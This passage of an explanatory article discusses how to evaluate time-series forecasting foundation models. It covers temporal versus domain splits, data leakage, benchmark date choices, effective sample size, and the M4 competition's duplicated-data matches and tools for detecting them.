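# Temporal and domain splits in the evaluation of time-series forecasting models

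## Forecasting models, training data and test sets

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a shop's daily sales or a city's hourly electricity use. Time-series forecasting models predict later values from earlier ones. Forecasters evaluate a model by comparing its forecasts with a test set, which is data they hold back during training. The comparison is a guide to how well the model will forecast in future use only if the model had no access to the values it was supposed to predict.

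For decades forecasters separated training data from test data by date, fitting a model to the early part of a series and testing it on the late part. Since 2023 companies and research groups have published models trained on enormous collections of series and meant to forecast series outside the collection. Testers mostly evaluate these models on whole series or whole fields left out of the training data (a domain split). Less often they test only on dates after the training data end (a temporal split), or combine the two. Evidence conflicts on whether testing the models on new series from old dates overstates their accuracy, and by how much.

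### Origin, context and horizon

Suppose a grid operator forecasts a city's electricity demand for each hour of Monday at the end of Sunday. The end of Sunday is the forecast origin, the latest time from which the model may use data. The horizon is the number of future steps to forecast, here 24 hourly steps. The context is the data the model receives as input, here the 336 hourly demand values from the past two weeks.

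*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) compares forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of power, in nine Nordic zones. Each forecast covers 96 hours from its origin, which is midnight UTC on each day, and every model's context ends at the origin. The researchers used an origin only if they had the true values for all 96 hours, which left 361 origins per zone in 2025, the last on 27 December.

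Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write a forecast as

ŷₜ₊ₕ = g(Xₜ, θ)

where t is the origin, h the number of steps ahead, Xₜ the data that the model receives at the origin, and θ the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Data can therefore enter a forecast by two doors, as input and through θ. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026), a study of pretrained forecasting models, accordingly requires both the input and the training data to stop at the date of the forecast. An operator who ends the context on Sunday has met half of that requirement. The parameters may still come from data that run through the following week.

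### Local and global models

A local model is fitted only to the series it forecasts. Classical methods such as ARIMA, which predicts each value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors, usually work this way. If the city has 300 substations, the operator fits 300 separate local models. A global model has one set of parameters fitted to all 300 series together.

To train a simple global model, the operator slides a window along each series. Each position of the window gives one training example, say 24 consecutive values as inputs and the 25th as the value to predict. The operator then combines the examples from all 300 substations and fits one function to them. As Hewamalage and colleagues point out, the trained global model still forecasts a substation from that substation's own past values. Whatever the other 299 contributed is in θ, not in the input.

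Montero-Manso and Hyndman, in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020), showed that local and global methods are equally general. Global models have a practical advantage. Each new substation adds another local model with its own parameters, while the global model stays the same size, so forecasters can make it more complex. Neural networks gain most from this, since *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) notes that a network with millions of parameters needs a large set of related series to train on. According to *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), a global model won the M5, a large public forecasting contest, and global models won all the recent forecasting contests on the website Kaggle.

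A global model can also forecast related series that were absent from its training data, as *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) explains. The operator could apply it to a substation that opened last month. A local model cannot do this because it has no parameters until someone fits it to the new series.

Local models made testing easy. The forecaster chose a cut-off date, fitted the model to the values before it and scored the forecasts of the values after it. The model's input and parameters both came from the same series, on the same side of the cut. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) slightly understate the risks in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* when they write that the only pitfall was getting the order of training and test data wrong. Hewamalage and colleagues also describe forecasters who smooth or rescale a whole series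 before they cut it. If a forecaster divides all demand figures by the year's peak, and the peak falls after the cut, every training value contains information from the test period. But this mistake affects only one series, and the forecaster can avoid it by computing the scale from the values before the cut.

With a global model, every series must have the same training cutoff date. The test is sound if the operator cuts the data for all 300 substations at the end of Sunday, but if 299 of the series run on for another month, the training data cover the heatwave that raised demand at the 300th during its test period. Hewamalage and colleagues judged in 2022 that this was seldom a big problem in practice, because series in real applications usually line up in time. That is a fair assumption for a single organisation that collects its own series and cuts them together, but it is much less safe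 for a model whose developer has gathered data from hundreds of places.

### Time series foundation models

A time series foundation model takes the global approach much further. A developer trains it once on a large collection of series, often from many domains (fields such as electricity, retail or web traffic), and users then apply it to their own series. A zero-shot forecast is a forecast of a series that was not used in the model's training or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), whatever dates the series covers. In forecasting, Meyer and colleagues explain, "zero-shot" means that the series is new but the task is the same, whereas for language models it refers to new kinds of task.

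Pretrained forecasting models are attractive because they are convenient. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), the statistician Rob Hyndman describes an organisation that can apply one pretrained model to a new dataset and get forecasts without training or choosing a model. He regards this as a real change in how people produce forecasts, but says no general change in accuracy has yet been demonstrated.

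Amazon's Chronos is one of three model families that come up repeatedly in research on evaluation. According to TS-Arena's *Chronos*, a profile on a public leaderboard, the original method rescales a series and sorts its values into a fixed set of bins, so that each value becomes a token, like a word in a language model. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, is then trained to predict the next token. The current version, Amazon's *Chronos-2*, has 120 million parameters and gives its forecasts as quantiles, values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. It accepts up to 8,192 steps of context, or about eleven months of hourly data, compared with 512 steps, or about three weeks, for the first Chronos.

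Google Research released the first TimesFM in 2024. TimesFM models process a series in patches of 32 time steps. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) introduced the current version on 31 August 2026, with 330 million parameters and a training corpus of more than a trillion real and synthetic time points. Earlier versions forecast a series from its own history alone, but TimesFM-3 can also use related series and events known in advance, such as planned promotions.

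The third family, Moirai, comes from Salesforce. The developers trained the first version on about 27 billion observations from nine domains, according to TS-Arena's *Moirai*. In *Moirai 2.0*, Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a model trained on a new corpus of 36 million series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compared Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Moirai 2.0 in October 2026. In the same month, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) presented a newer family, whose largest model has 209 million parameters and ranks first on the three main public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench. A benchmark here is a fixed collection of test sets with agreed scoring rules. GIFT-Eval, for example, has 23 test sets from seven domains and a separate training corpus of about 230 billion data points.

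Amazon and Google both used all or part of the GIFT-Eval corpus. Amazon also trained Chronos-2 on its own earlier datasets, minus the test portion of any that overlap with GIFT-Eval. For TimesFM-3, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* lists the GIFT-Eval corpus minus the datasets that overlap with fev-bench, Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, and Google search trends up to the end of 2022. These exclusions keep the test data out of training. Neither company mentions removing other series that cover the same dates as the test data.

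### Error measures

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between forecast and outcome, ignoring its sign. If the operator's forecast is 10 megawatts too low in one hour and 30 too high in the next, the MAE over the two hours is 20 megawatts. The MAE has the units of the series, so it can't be meaningfully averaged across series with different units, such as electricity demand in megawatts and ice cream sales.

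Hyndman and Koehler solved this with the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). It divides the MAE by the average error that a very simple method makes on the training part of the same series. The simple method is the naïve forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one:

MASE = MAE ÷ [ (1/(T−1)) · Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| ]

where T is the number of training values and the sum runs from the second of them to the last. If past demand was 500, 540, 520 and 560 megawatts, the naïve errors are 40, 20 and 40, their mean is 33.3, and an MAE of 20 gives a MASE of 20 ÷ 33.3 = 0.6.

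A MASE below 1 means the forecast errors were smaller on average than those of the naïve method on past data. A MASE above 1 does not necessarily mean the forecast is bad, because the naïve method in the formula predicts only one step ahead, which is easier than predicting 24 steps ahead. Scores therefore tend to rise with the horizon. For series with a daily or weekly pattern, forecasters often use a seasonal version of the naïve method, which repeats the value from the same hour of the previous day or week. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against comparing MASE values calculated with different horizons or baseline methods.

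Cross-entropy applies to models that output probabilities, as the first Chronos does for its bins. Each step contributes −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the bin containing the true value. Cross-entropy is the average of these numbers, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right bin a probability of one half scores 0.69, and one that always gives it a quarter scores 1.39. A fall of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities on the true bins rose by about 10 per cent.

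### Direct and indirect leakage

Leakage is training a model on information that would not have been available at the time of the forecast. In direct leakage, one of two forms that Meyer and colleagues distinguish, the training data include the test observations. A model trained on a city's demand for a given Monday may forecast that Monday well because its parameters have stored some of that day's data.

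Indirect leakage occurs when the training data excludes the test observations but includes related series from the test period. For example, a model tested on one city's demand on a Monday may have been trained on a neighbouring city's demand for the same Monday, which reflects the weather that affected both cities.

Direct leakage is hard to rule out because many developers use the same public data. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 foundation models and found that only 6 per cent had never been used to train or fine-tune any of them. The foundation models Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used as a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM. Copies of a dataset can also have different names. One electricity dataset appears as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL", so a developer who searches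 for one name will miss the others. In principle, developers can prevent direct leakage by finding every copy of the test series and excluding it from the training data.

Excluding the test series from the training data does not prevent indirect leakage, because other training series may cover the same dates. If the operator tests TimesFM-3 on the city's demand for March 2023, and this city appears nowhere in the training data, the forecast is zero-shot and free of direct leakage. But the training data still include Wikipedia page views for that month, and perhaps demand from other cities. A MASE of 0.6 might mean that the model would do as well next month, or that these other series had given it information about demand in March 2023. Meyer and colleagues take the second possibility seriously, but concede that the size of the effect in real foundation models is largely unknown.

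## What splits by time, by domain and by both measure

A test of a pretrained model measures different things depending on whether the developer trained the model on the test series and whether the test dates fall before or after the training cutoff. The training cutoff is the latest date of any observation that the developer used to train or tune the model. Together, these two conditions give four kinds of test, each suited to a different question and practical use.

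| | Test dates before the training cutoff | Test dates after the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Series in the training data** | Can the model reproduce or fill in a record it has mostly seen? *Use: repairing gaps in old data* | Can the model continue a series it knows? *Use: a grid operator forecasting its own substations next week* |
| **Series not in the training data** | Do patterns from other series carry over to a new series from the same years? *Use: reconstructing months missing from a newly acquired shop's sales records* | Do those patterns carry over to a new series in a period that no training series covers? *Use: a company forecasting next month's sales with a downloaded model* |

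A test on series and dates in the training data is weak evidence of forecasting ability, because the model may have memorized the values. Other tests have the same problem when their test data leak directly into training. The classical test is a temporal split, which evaluates the model on later dates from series it was trained on. This suits an operator who will keep forecasting the same 300 substations, but it doesn't measure how well the model would forecast a substation that opens next year.

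A domain split tests a model on new series, usually from dates that the training data also covers. Few people need such forecasts, since nobody forecasting next month has a model trained on next month's data from other series. Testers use the split to estimate how well a model forecasts new series at later dates, which is what companies use foundation models for. The estimate is fair only if training on other series from the test period didn't help the model. A combined split avoids this problem by testing new series on dates after the training cutoff.

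The column a test belongs in depends on the model as well as the data. Electricity demand from 2022 comes after the cutoff of a model trained on data up to 2020 but before that of a model trained on data up to 2023, so a single leaderboard can mix two kinds of test.

A domain split needs a definition of "new", which can mean a new series from a familiar dataset, a new dataset from a familiar field, or a new field. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) treats a series as seen even if the developer trained only on its early part and never on the test values. But it may treat a series as new if the model was trained on the same data at another frequency, such as hourly demand from the same meters when the test uses daily totals. Meyer and colleagues object that the two versions remain highly correlated and should count as dependent.

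### Rolling the forecast origin

A forecaster can run any of these tests once or repeat it from a sequence of dates, called origins. The repeated version is rolling-origin evaluation. At each origin the model receives the values up to that date and forecasts the next H steps, and the forecaster averages the errors over all the origins. The grid operator might forecast one week from the start of each month in a year, which gives 12 test windows. The Nordic carbon-intensity comparison uses rolling-origin evaluation.

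The forecaster can refit the model at each origin, or fit it once before the first origin and then move only the input window forward. Meyer and colleagues point out that the second procedure needs computing time only for the forecasts themselves. It is also the natural choice for a pretrained model, whose parameters stay the same anyway.

Rolling the origin keeps later data out of a model's input, but the model's parameters may already have been fitted to that data. If a developer trained a model on data up to 2023, every origin in 2021 is inside the training period, regardless of how the tester orders the windows.

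Meyer and colleagues find that papers on foundation models mostly use many series with only one split in each. They give TSFM-Bench and GIFT-Eval as prominent examples of testing across series, and fev-bench and TempusBench as early examples of testing across both series and time. The dates and origins of the four benchmarks do not quite fit that division.

### How the benchmarks set their dates

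*TSFM-Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) contains 21 datasets from ten domains. It splits each dataset by time into training, validation and test parts in the ratio 7:1:2 or 6:2:2, and zero-shot models forecast only the test part. That part is a fifth of the dataset, which is about 12 days for a set of traffic readings taken every five minutes and about 12 years for a set of monthly American economic indicators. The datasets are not all split at the same calendar date, and the split dates have no connection with any model's training cutoff.

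*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reserves the final 10 per cent of each dataset for testing and rolls through it in non-overlapping windows, each as long as the forecast horizon. Each series is therefore split once but forecast from several origins where the data allow. The datasets hold 144,000 series and yield 97 test configurations, because the same data can appear at several frequencies and with short, medium and long horizons. The benchmark's training corpus has no date limit tied to the test windows, so a model trained on it is tested on new series but not necessarily on new dates.

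Shchur and colleagues at Amazon built fev-bench, which has 100 tasks from 96 datasets. It uses up to 20 forecast origins for datasets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 for those with 10 to 2,000 series, and one for larger datasets. Developers who submit a model must declare every task whose dataset they trained on. The researchers then replace the model's results on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model. The substitution affected 28 per cent of the tasks for Moirai 2.0, 10 per cent for TimesFM 2.5 and none for Chronos-2.

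The declaration covers datasets but not dates. One fev-bench dataset contains sales data from the Rossmann drugstore chain that Kaggle used for a contest in 2015. A developer who trained a model on other retailers' sales from the same months does not have to declare that data. For a model with training data up to 2023, this task is a domain split with rolling origins, not a combined split as defined in the grid.

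For *TempusBench*, Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) assembled 73 datasets that they say are absent from the training data of the open foundation models. They slide a window along each series, which they say avoids look-ahead bias. This is true of ARIMA and the other models they fit inside each window, but a pretrained model's parameters are set beforehand and may reflect data from the period being forecast. The datasets include hourly pollution in Madrid from 2001 to 2022 and daily gold prices from 2015 to 2021, years that many training collections also cover.

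New datasets also stop being unseen once developers train on them. *It's TIME* (2026) introduced another 50 new datasets for zero-shot tests, but Shchur and colleagues observe that nothing stops developers from training on them later. Goktas and colleagues expect their own datasets to be used for training too, and are working on tests with data that update continually.

*Impermanent* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests forecasts on later dates. It collects the forecasts before the outcomes exist and scores them once the outcomes are known. Its first version covers only activity on the software-development site GitHub, so it gives strong evidence about later dates but very little about other fields. The large benchmarks give strong evidence about a range of fields but very little about later dates.

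### The case for testing across fields

A developer who offers one model for hospitals, shops and power grids should test it in all three fields, because a temporal split in one doesn't measure performance in the others. Old public data allow developers to run this broad test immediately. If they instead test the model on forecasts of future values, they may wait months for the outcomes, as Shchur and colleagues note. This delay makes such tests poorly suited to checking whether a recent change improved the model.

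Testing on a broad range of data also makes it harder to choose only flattering data. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods, from classical ones such as ARIMA to recent neural networks, on 13 common datasets. It then checked how high each method could rank on smaller selections of those datasets.

By choosing which four datasets to use, about the number in a typical paper, an author could present six of the 13 methods (46 per cent) as the best and 77 per cent as among the top three. Each of the six came first on at least one of the 715 possible sets of four. These percentages measure how much room authors have to mislead through selection, not how often a random choice of four datasets would mislead. Roque and colleagues also found that using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best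 by about 40 per cent, and that the rankings of neural networks depended more on the selection of datasets than those of classical methods did.

The zero-shot scores in TSFM-Bench show that, even within one field, an author's choice of dataset can determine which model scores better. On a Covid-19 dataset, Li and colleagues report a mean squared error of 1.46 for Chronos and 13.28 for TimesFM. On a dataset of influenza-like illness, the order reverses, with 2.87 for Chronos and 1.81 for TimesFM.

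*Position* (2026) argues that scores pooled across domains can mislead someone choosing a model for one application, and it calls for separate benchmarks in each domain. As evidence, it describes tests of seven foundation models on 72 datasets from healthcare, finance, energy, nature, transport and retail, in which performance varied substantially between domains.

Model rankings on GIFT-Eval differed by domain. Aksu and colleagues found that the largest Moirai model had the best average rank in economics and finance, at 3.2. In web and cloud operations its average rank was 8.4, and the leader was PatchTST, a neural network that they trained separately on each dataset. Overall rankings may be more stable than rankings within a domain. When Shchur and colleagues gave every domain in fev-bench equal weight, the ranking of models hardly changed. A hospital choosing a model would still need the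 scores for health data.

### Many series in one calendar window

A test on thousands of new series with no leakage can still be weak evidence if the series all cover the same short period. Suppose the operator tests a model on all 300 substations during one week, and a heatwave that week makes the model underestimate demand at nearly every substation. The 300 results mostly reflect that one event, and the same model might have scored well everywhere in a mild week.

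*Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) notes that scores on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench are typically averages over thousands of series. Even with that many series, the averages become less precise the more the errors on different series move together.

Let eᵢ be the model's error on series i. Assume that the errors on all N series have the same variance σ², and that the errors on any two series have the same correlation r. Here r describes what would happen over many possible test periods: it is high if a bad week for one series is usually a bad week for the others. The variance of the average error is the sum of N variances and N(N−1) covariances, divided by N²:

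Var(ē) = [Nσ² + N(N−1)rσ²] ÷ N² = (σ²/N) · [1 + (N−1)r]

If the errors were independent, an average over n series would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent series:

N_eff = N ÷ [1 + (N−1)r]

With 1,000 series and a correlation of r = 0.3, the effective number is 1,000 ÷ 300.7, or about 3.3. Adding 9,000 more series barely changes this number, because it cannot exceed 1/r, or about 3.33. Treating the 1,000 errors as independent would make the calculated standard error about 17 times too small.

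Adding test periods helps far more than adding series. If the operator repeats the test in 12 windows far enough apart for their shocks to be unrelated, each window adds about 3.3 to the effective number, for a total of about 40. Even 10 series in 12 windows, which take only 120 forecasts, give an effective number of about 32, nearly ten times that of 10,000 series in one window.

The tester cannot detect the problem from one window's results. A heatwave that raises every error by the same amount leaves the spread between substations unchanged. Resampling the substations, a common way to calculate a confidence interval, would then produce a narrow interval around a figure that applies only to one unusual week.

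The value of 0.3 is an illustration, and equal correlation between all pairs is a strong assumption, since series from neighbouring substations are far more correlated than series from a substation and a bookshop. If the variances are equal, the formula still holds when r is the average correlation over all pairs, which can be much lower in a varied benchmark. For example, if the 1,000 series come from 20 fields with 50 series each, with a correlation of 0.3 within a field and none between fields, the effective number rises from 3.3 to about 64.

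This is another reason to test across fields, but it weakens quickly if the fields are correlated. A correlation of just 0.05, which a recession or pandemic might produce, reduces the 64 to about 16.

Comparisons between models can also be more reliable than the scores themselves. If two models miss the heatwave by the same amount, subtracting one score from the other removes the shared error. The reliability of the comparison then depends on how correlated the score differences are across substations, and that correlation may be small. It stays large if one model forecasts heatwaves better than the other, because a single hot week then shifts the difference in that model's favour at every substation.

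By this reasoning, fev-bench assigns its windows unhelpfully, because it uses the fewest origins for the datasets with the most series, and more series cannot replace more dates. At a correlation of 0.3 between series, a dataset with 2,001 series and one window has an effective number of 3.3, while one with nine series and 20 unrelated windows has an effective number of 53. Consecutive windows are related, so the real gap is probably smaller, but it still clearly favors more windows. The 97 configurations of GIFT-Eval similarly overstate the evidence, because many of them repeat a dataset with a different horizon. Shchur and colleagues avoided such repeats in fev-bench on the grounds that they produce correlated tasks and add little.

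Shchur and colleagues limit the number of windows partly to save computing time. This is a weak reason for a pretrained model, since additional origins require no training. In their measurements, Chronos-2 took a median of 0.8 seconds per 100 series and window. At that speed, 10,000 series take 80 seconds for one window and 16 minutes for 12. Computing time matters more for slower models. TabPFN-TS, at 109 seconds per 100 series, would need about 36 hours for the same series and 12 windows.

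Even then, the tester can save time by dropping series instead of dates. Testing a random sample of 500 series in 12 windows takes 6,000 forecasts, fewer than the 10,000 needed to test every series in one window, and the effective number is still about 40.

Short records are a better reason for using few windows. In fev-bench, a series must have at least 2H + 1 observations before the first window, where H is the horizon. With five years of monthly data and a horizon of 12 months, the first 25 months must come before the first window, and the remaining 35 have room for only two non-overlapping windows.

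## The M4 competition: series cut at different dates

Forecasters usually test a model on the last part of each series, which *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes as the standard protocol for both local and global models. If all the series end on the same day, this split divides the collection at a single date. If they end on different days, some of the training data come from later dates than some of the test data, even though the training data come first within each series.

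### Per-series cutoffs and a global cutoff

Suppose the grid operator has records from two substations, one ending on 31 March and the other on 30 June, and holds out the last 14 days of each. The first substation's test period is 18 to 31 March. The second substation's training data run to 16 June, so they cover that whole test period and the 11 weeks after it. A global model fitted to both records can therefore have indirect leakage.

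The operator can prevent this with a global cutoff, one calendar date that separates training from test data for every series. With a cutoff of 17 March, both substations have a clean test on the following 14 days, but the operator can no longer use 13 weeks of the second record for training.

Let cᵢ be the last training date of series i, and H the length of its test period. Another series j has training data from after cᵢ whenever cⱼ > cᵢ. If series j has no gaps and started early enough, its training data cover the whole test period when cⱼ ≥ cᵢ + H. If 1,000 series all have different cutoffs, only the one with the latest cutoff is certain to have a test period that no other series' training data overlap.

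How much this matters depends on how closely the series are related. Hewamalage and colleagues give Covid-19 and a global economic collapse as examples of shocks that can affect every series in a dataset. They name the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions as cases where the series do not line up in time.

Recommender systems, which predict what a user will click or buy next, have the same problem. Developers often hold out each user's latest actions. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that the training data may then include what other users did after the action to be predicted. *Time to Split* (2025) compared holding out each user's last action with using one cutoff date for everyone. The per-user split agreed less well with realistic tests and could change which model ranked higher.

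A global cutoff is easy to apply when all the series cover the same period. *QuitoBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, cuts every series at midnight on 28 July 2023 and tests on the following 23 days. Data from many sources may have no suitable common cutoff. *INTENT* (2026), a benchmark of user behaviour, sets a separate cutoff for each of its five datasets because two end in 2020 and another begins in 2022.

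Different end dates have the advantage of spreading the tests over many calendar periods, so a single heatwave cannot dominate the average score. Hewamalage and colleagues think one forecast origin per series may be enough for competitions like M3 and M4.

### Forecasting by finding a match

M4 was a public contest that ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018 and used 100,000 series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. Its daily section had 4,227 series, between 93 and 9,919 days long, and entrants had to forecast the next 14 days of each. They did not have the dates of the series, according to OpenML's *M4-competition-daily* (2024). Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), who entered the contest, warned in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* that some series might be ahead of others in time. They thought the unknown dates ruled out any method that forecasts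 one series from others.

A team of 24 students and one instructor at the University of Tartu found a way to do it without dates. Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, call their method the correlator. It forecasts a series in five steps:

1. Take the last 14 values of the series.
2. Compare them with every run of 14 consecutive values, anywhere in the 4,227 series, that has at least 14 more values after it. Choose the run with the highest Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two runs have exactly the same shape, whatever their level and scale.
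3. Accept the match only if the correlation is at least 0.9999.
4. Take the 14 values that came after the match and rescale them to fit the series.
5. Use the result as the forecast, unless its standard deviation is more than 2.5 times that of the last 14 values. In that case, try the next-best match.

The rescaling in step 4 turns each value x into

f(x) = (x − mₖ) · (sⱼ ÷ sₖ) + mⱼ

where mₖ and sₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the matching run, and mⱼ and sⱼ are those of the last 14 values of the series to be forecast. Suppose these 14 values have a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10, and the matching run has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. If the next value after the match is 53, the forecast is (53 − 50) × 10 ÷ 2 + 200 = 215.

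When the correlator found no acceptable match, the team used the median of five ordinary forecasts, including the naïve forecast, two ARIMA models and exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight. The team set the correlation threshold very high because two unrelated runs of only 14 values can easily look alike.

To choose its methods, the team hid the last 14 available days of every series and forecast them. The cutoff dates again differed between series, so a method that benefited from overlapping dates or copied data in the contest would also have done well in validation, and the team could not have detected the problem this way.

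### What the correlator gained

M4 scored forecasts by the overall weighted average, or OWA. It combines MASE with sMAPE, a percentage error that divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome. Each measure is divided by its value for the naïve forecast, and the OWA is the mean of the two ratios. A method with 80 per cent of the naïve MASE and 90 per cent of the naïve sMAPE scores 0.85, and the naïve forecast scores 1.

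After the organisers released the test values, Ingel and colleagues measured what each part of their method contributed. The correlator applied to 518 series, 12 per cent of the daily set, and scored 0.092 on them, so its errors were less than a tenth of the naïve forecast's. On all 4,227 series, the five ordinary methods scored 0.995 without the correlator and 0.903 with it. The team's entry scored worse, at 0.930, because of two bugs, one of which restricted the correlator to the first 2,138 series.

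Ordinary forecasting methods did much worse on these data. Exponential smoothing, the best of the team's single methods, scored 0.996, and a benchmark that averages three kinds of exponential smoothing scored 0.979. By looking up matches for one series in eight, the team improved on the naïve forecast by over four times as much as this benchmark did.

The gain varied widely by field. The correlator cut the score from 1.020 to 0.776 on macroeconomic series, but only from 1.008 to 1.007 on industrial series. The gain was larger on macroeconomic series because the correlator found more matches there, so it does not show that the method was better at macroeconomics. Matches were also rarer outside the daily and hourly data. The correlator applied to 6 per cent of the hourly series and to less than 3 per cent of the weekly, monthly, quarterly and yearly series.

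A slightly lower threshold would have helped. At 0.999 the correlator applied to 794 series and the score for the whole daily set fell to 0.863. At 0.99 it applied to 1,772 series but did less well on them, scoring 0.709, probably because many of the extra matches were coincidences.

### Later dates or faulty data

The organisers published the start dates of the series after the contest, so Ingel and colleagues could check how often the correlator had used information from the future. It had used future information in only 26 per cent of the cases where it was applied. When they restricted it to past values, it scored 0.917 on the daily set and kept about 85 per cent of the improvement from 0.995 to 0.903. With the threshold at 0.999, the restricted version scored 0.895 and kept about three-quarters of the improvement at that threshold.

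Using past values from another series is legitimate if that series moves first, as a wholesale price might move before a retail price. But many of the M4 matches were too long and too exact to be explained by one series leading another. Ingel and colleagues slid each series along every other one and calculated the correlation over the whole overlap instead of over 14 values. They found a correlation of at least 0.995 for 1,083 series. After removing cases in which a single large jump had produced the correlation, they had 1,004 matches, some about 4,000 days long. They sorted these into four types and measured how well each type predicted the test values.

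| Type of match | Number | OWA | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-correlation:** the end of a series repeats its own beginning | 12 | 0.482 | Duplicated data within the series |
| **Mutual:** the end of each series matches the beginning of the other | 202 | 0.030 | Segments of a record in the wrong order |
| **Synchronised:** two series match on the same dates | 23 | 0.202 | One series continues through the other's test period |
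| **Unsynchronised:** two series match on different dates | 767 | 0.166 | Wrong start dates in some cases |

Only 23 of the matches were synchronised, and these are the closest to the example of the two substations. An unsynchronised match can also reveal a series' future values if the matching values come from later dates. In one unsynchronised pair, the two series had the same listed start date but matched almost perfectly only after the researchers shifted one of them, so at least one of the dates may be wrong.

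Errors like this also make the 26 per cent figure uncertain, because it depends on the published dates. OpenML warns that some M4 dates are ambiguous because the source gives only two digits for the year, so "17" could mean 1817, 1917 or 2017. Its copy of the daily data contains 32,583 different dates, about 89 years' worth, although the longest series covers only 27 years. The series may be that spread out, or some may be dated to the wrong century.

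Ingel and colleagues write that the evidence strongly suggests faulty data were the only reason the correlator could forecast the future from the past. In their conclusion they are more cautious, writing only that they cannot rule this out. In *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, a commentary on M4, Fildes cites their work and calls the integrity of the daily data questionable.

M4 is therefore strong evidence that copied data can inflate scores, but weak evidence about indirect leakage. The correlator needs an almost exact match, whereas a global model could learn about a recession from series that only loosely resemble the test series. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two best M4 entries learned across series, but the correlator's results cannot show whether those entries benefited from data from later dates.

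### Whether to publish the dates

Ingel and colleagues recommend that future contests publish the start date of every series, so that entrants can exclude data from after the forecast origin. Makridakis, who organised the M competitions, and his co-authors recommend withholding the dates in contests like M4, because they might leak information about future values.

Both have a point, because an honest entrant needs the dates to avoid using later data, but someone determined to win could use them to find the original records and look up the answers. However, withholding the dates did not prevent leakage in M4, since the correlator worked without them. Organisers could avoid most of the dilemma by removing copies and cutting all the series at one date before release. Makridakis and colleagues also point out that leakage is impossible in a live contest, where entrants submit forecasts before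 the outcomes exist, though such contests are harder to run.

### Searching for copies with tsdataleaks

Organisers can search for copied data before a contest begins. Talagala (2020) presented a free R package for this in *A Tool to Detect Potential Data Leaks in Forecasting Competitions*, and a later paper, *tsdataleaks* (2024), describes how it works. The user supplies the training series, a segment length h and a correlation threshold. The package takes the last h values of each series, slides them along every series one step at a time and lists the positions where the correlation reaches the threshold. It ignores the sign of the correlation, so it also finds inverted copies.

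A second function plots the matches. A third identifies the type of copy, such as an exact duplicate or one with a constant added, and marks whether the match would help an entrant. A match helps only if the other series continues beyond it, because the continuation reveals the test values.

Talagala tried the package on the yearly series from M1, the first M competition, with h = 6 and a threshold of 1. It found seven matches, three of them useful. One involves the series YAB3, whose 19 training values are dated 1969 to 1987. The same values appear at the start of another series, YAM2, with dates from 1972 to 1990, except that 32,580 in one series is 32,850 in the other, which looks like a typing error.

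YAM2 has three more training values (476,008, 504,507 and 666,224), which nearly match the first three test values of YAB3 (476,087, 504,506 and 666,222). An entrant who noticed the match could have forecast half of YAB3's six-year test period almost perfectly. The two copies have dates three years apart, so at least one set must be wrong, and comparing values by date would not have revealed the match.

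A search for the end of the training data can miss a series that begins on the first day of the test period, even if that series contains all the test values. Organisers can find such copies by searching for the test values themselves, which entrants do not have. Neither search detects series that are not copies but were affected by the same heatwave or recession.

Comparing every series with every other also takes a lot of computation. The correlator's search of the M4 daily data requires about 42 billion correlations, and Talagala suggests using summary features of the series to reduce the work. The GIFT-Eval training corpus has about 23,000 times as many data points as the M4 daily set. For a collection that large, starting with a list of the dates each dataset covers takes much less computation and can also reveal overlaps between series that are not copies.

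## How overlapping time frames are found

To find training data that overlap a test period, an auditor can compare dates in four steps:

1. List every dataset that the developer used to train or tune the model, and every test set.
2. Find the first and last dates of each training dataset and each test window.
3. Pair each training dataset with each test window, and subtract the later of the two start dates from the earlier of the two end dates. A negative result means the pair does not overlap.
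4. For each pair that overlaps, ask whether the series share a place, such as a city, or a driver, such as a recession, that could have affected both.

In symbols, step 3 is

overlap = min(e₁, e₂) − max(s₁, s₂)

where s₁ and e₁ are the start and end of the training data, and s₂ and e₂ are those of the test window. With daily dates the auditor adds one day, because the first and last days both count. In the example of the two substations, one had a test period of 18 to 31 March and the other had training data up to 16 June. If the second record began before 18 March, the overlap is 13 + 1 = 14 days, which is the whole test period.

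Comparing 400 training datasets with 100 test windows takes only 40,000 subtractions. The hard parts are finding reliable dates and judging which overlaps matter.

### Overlaps in the Monash collection

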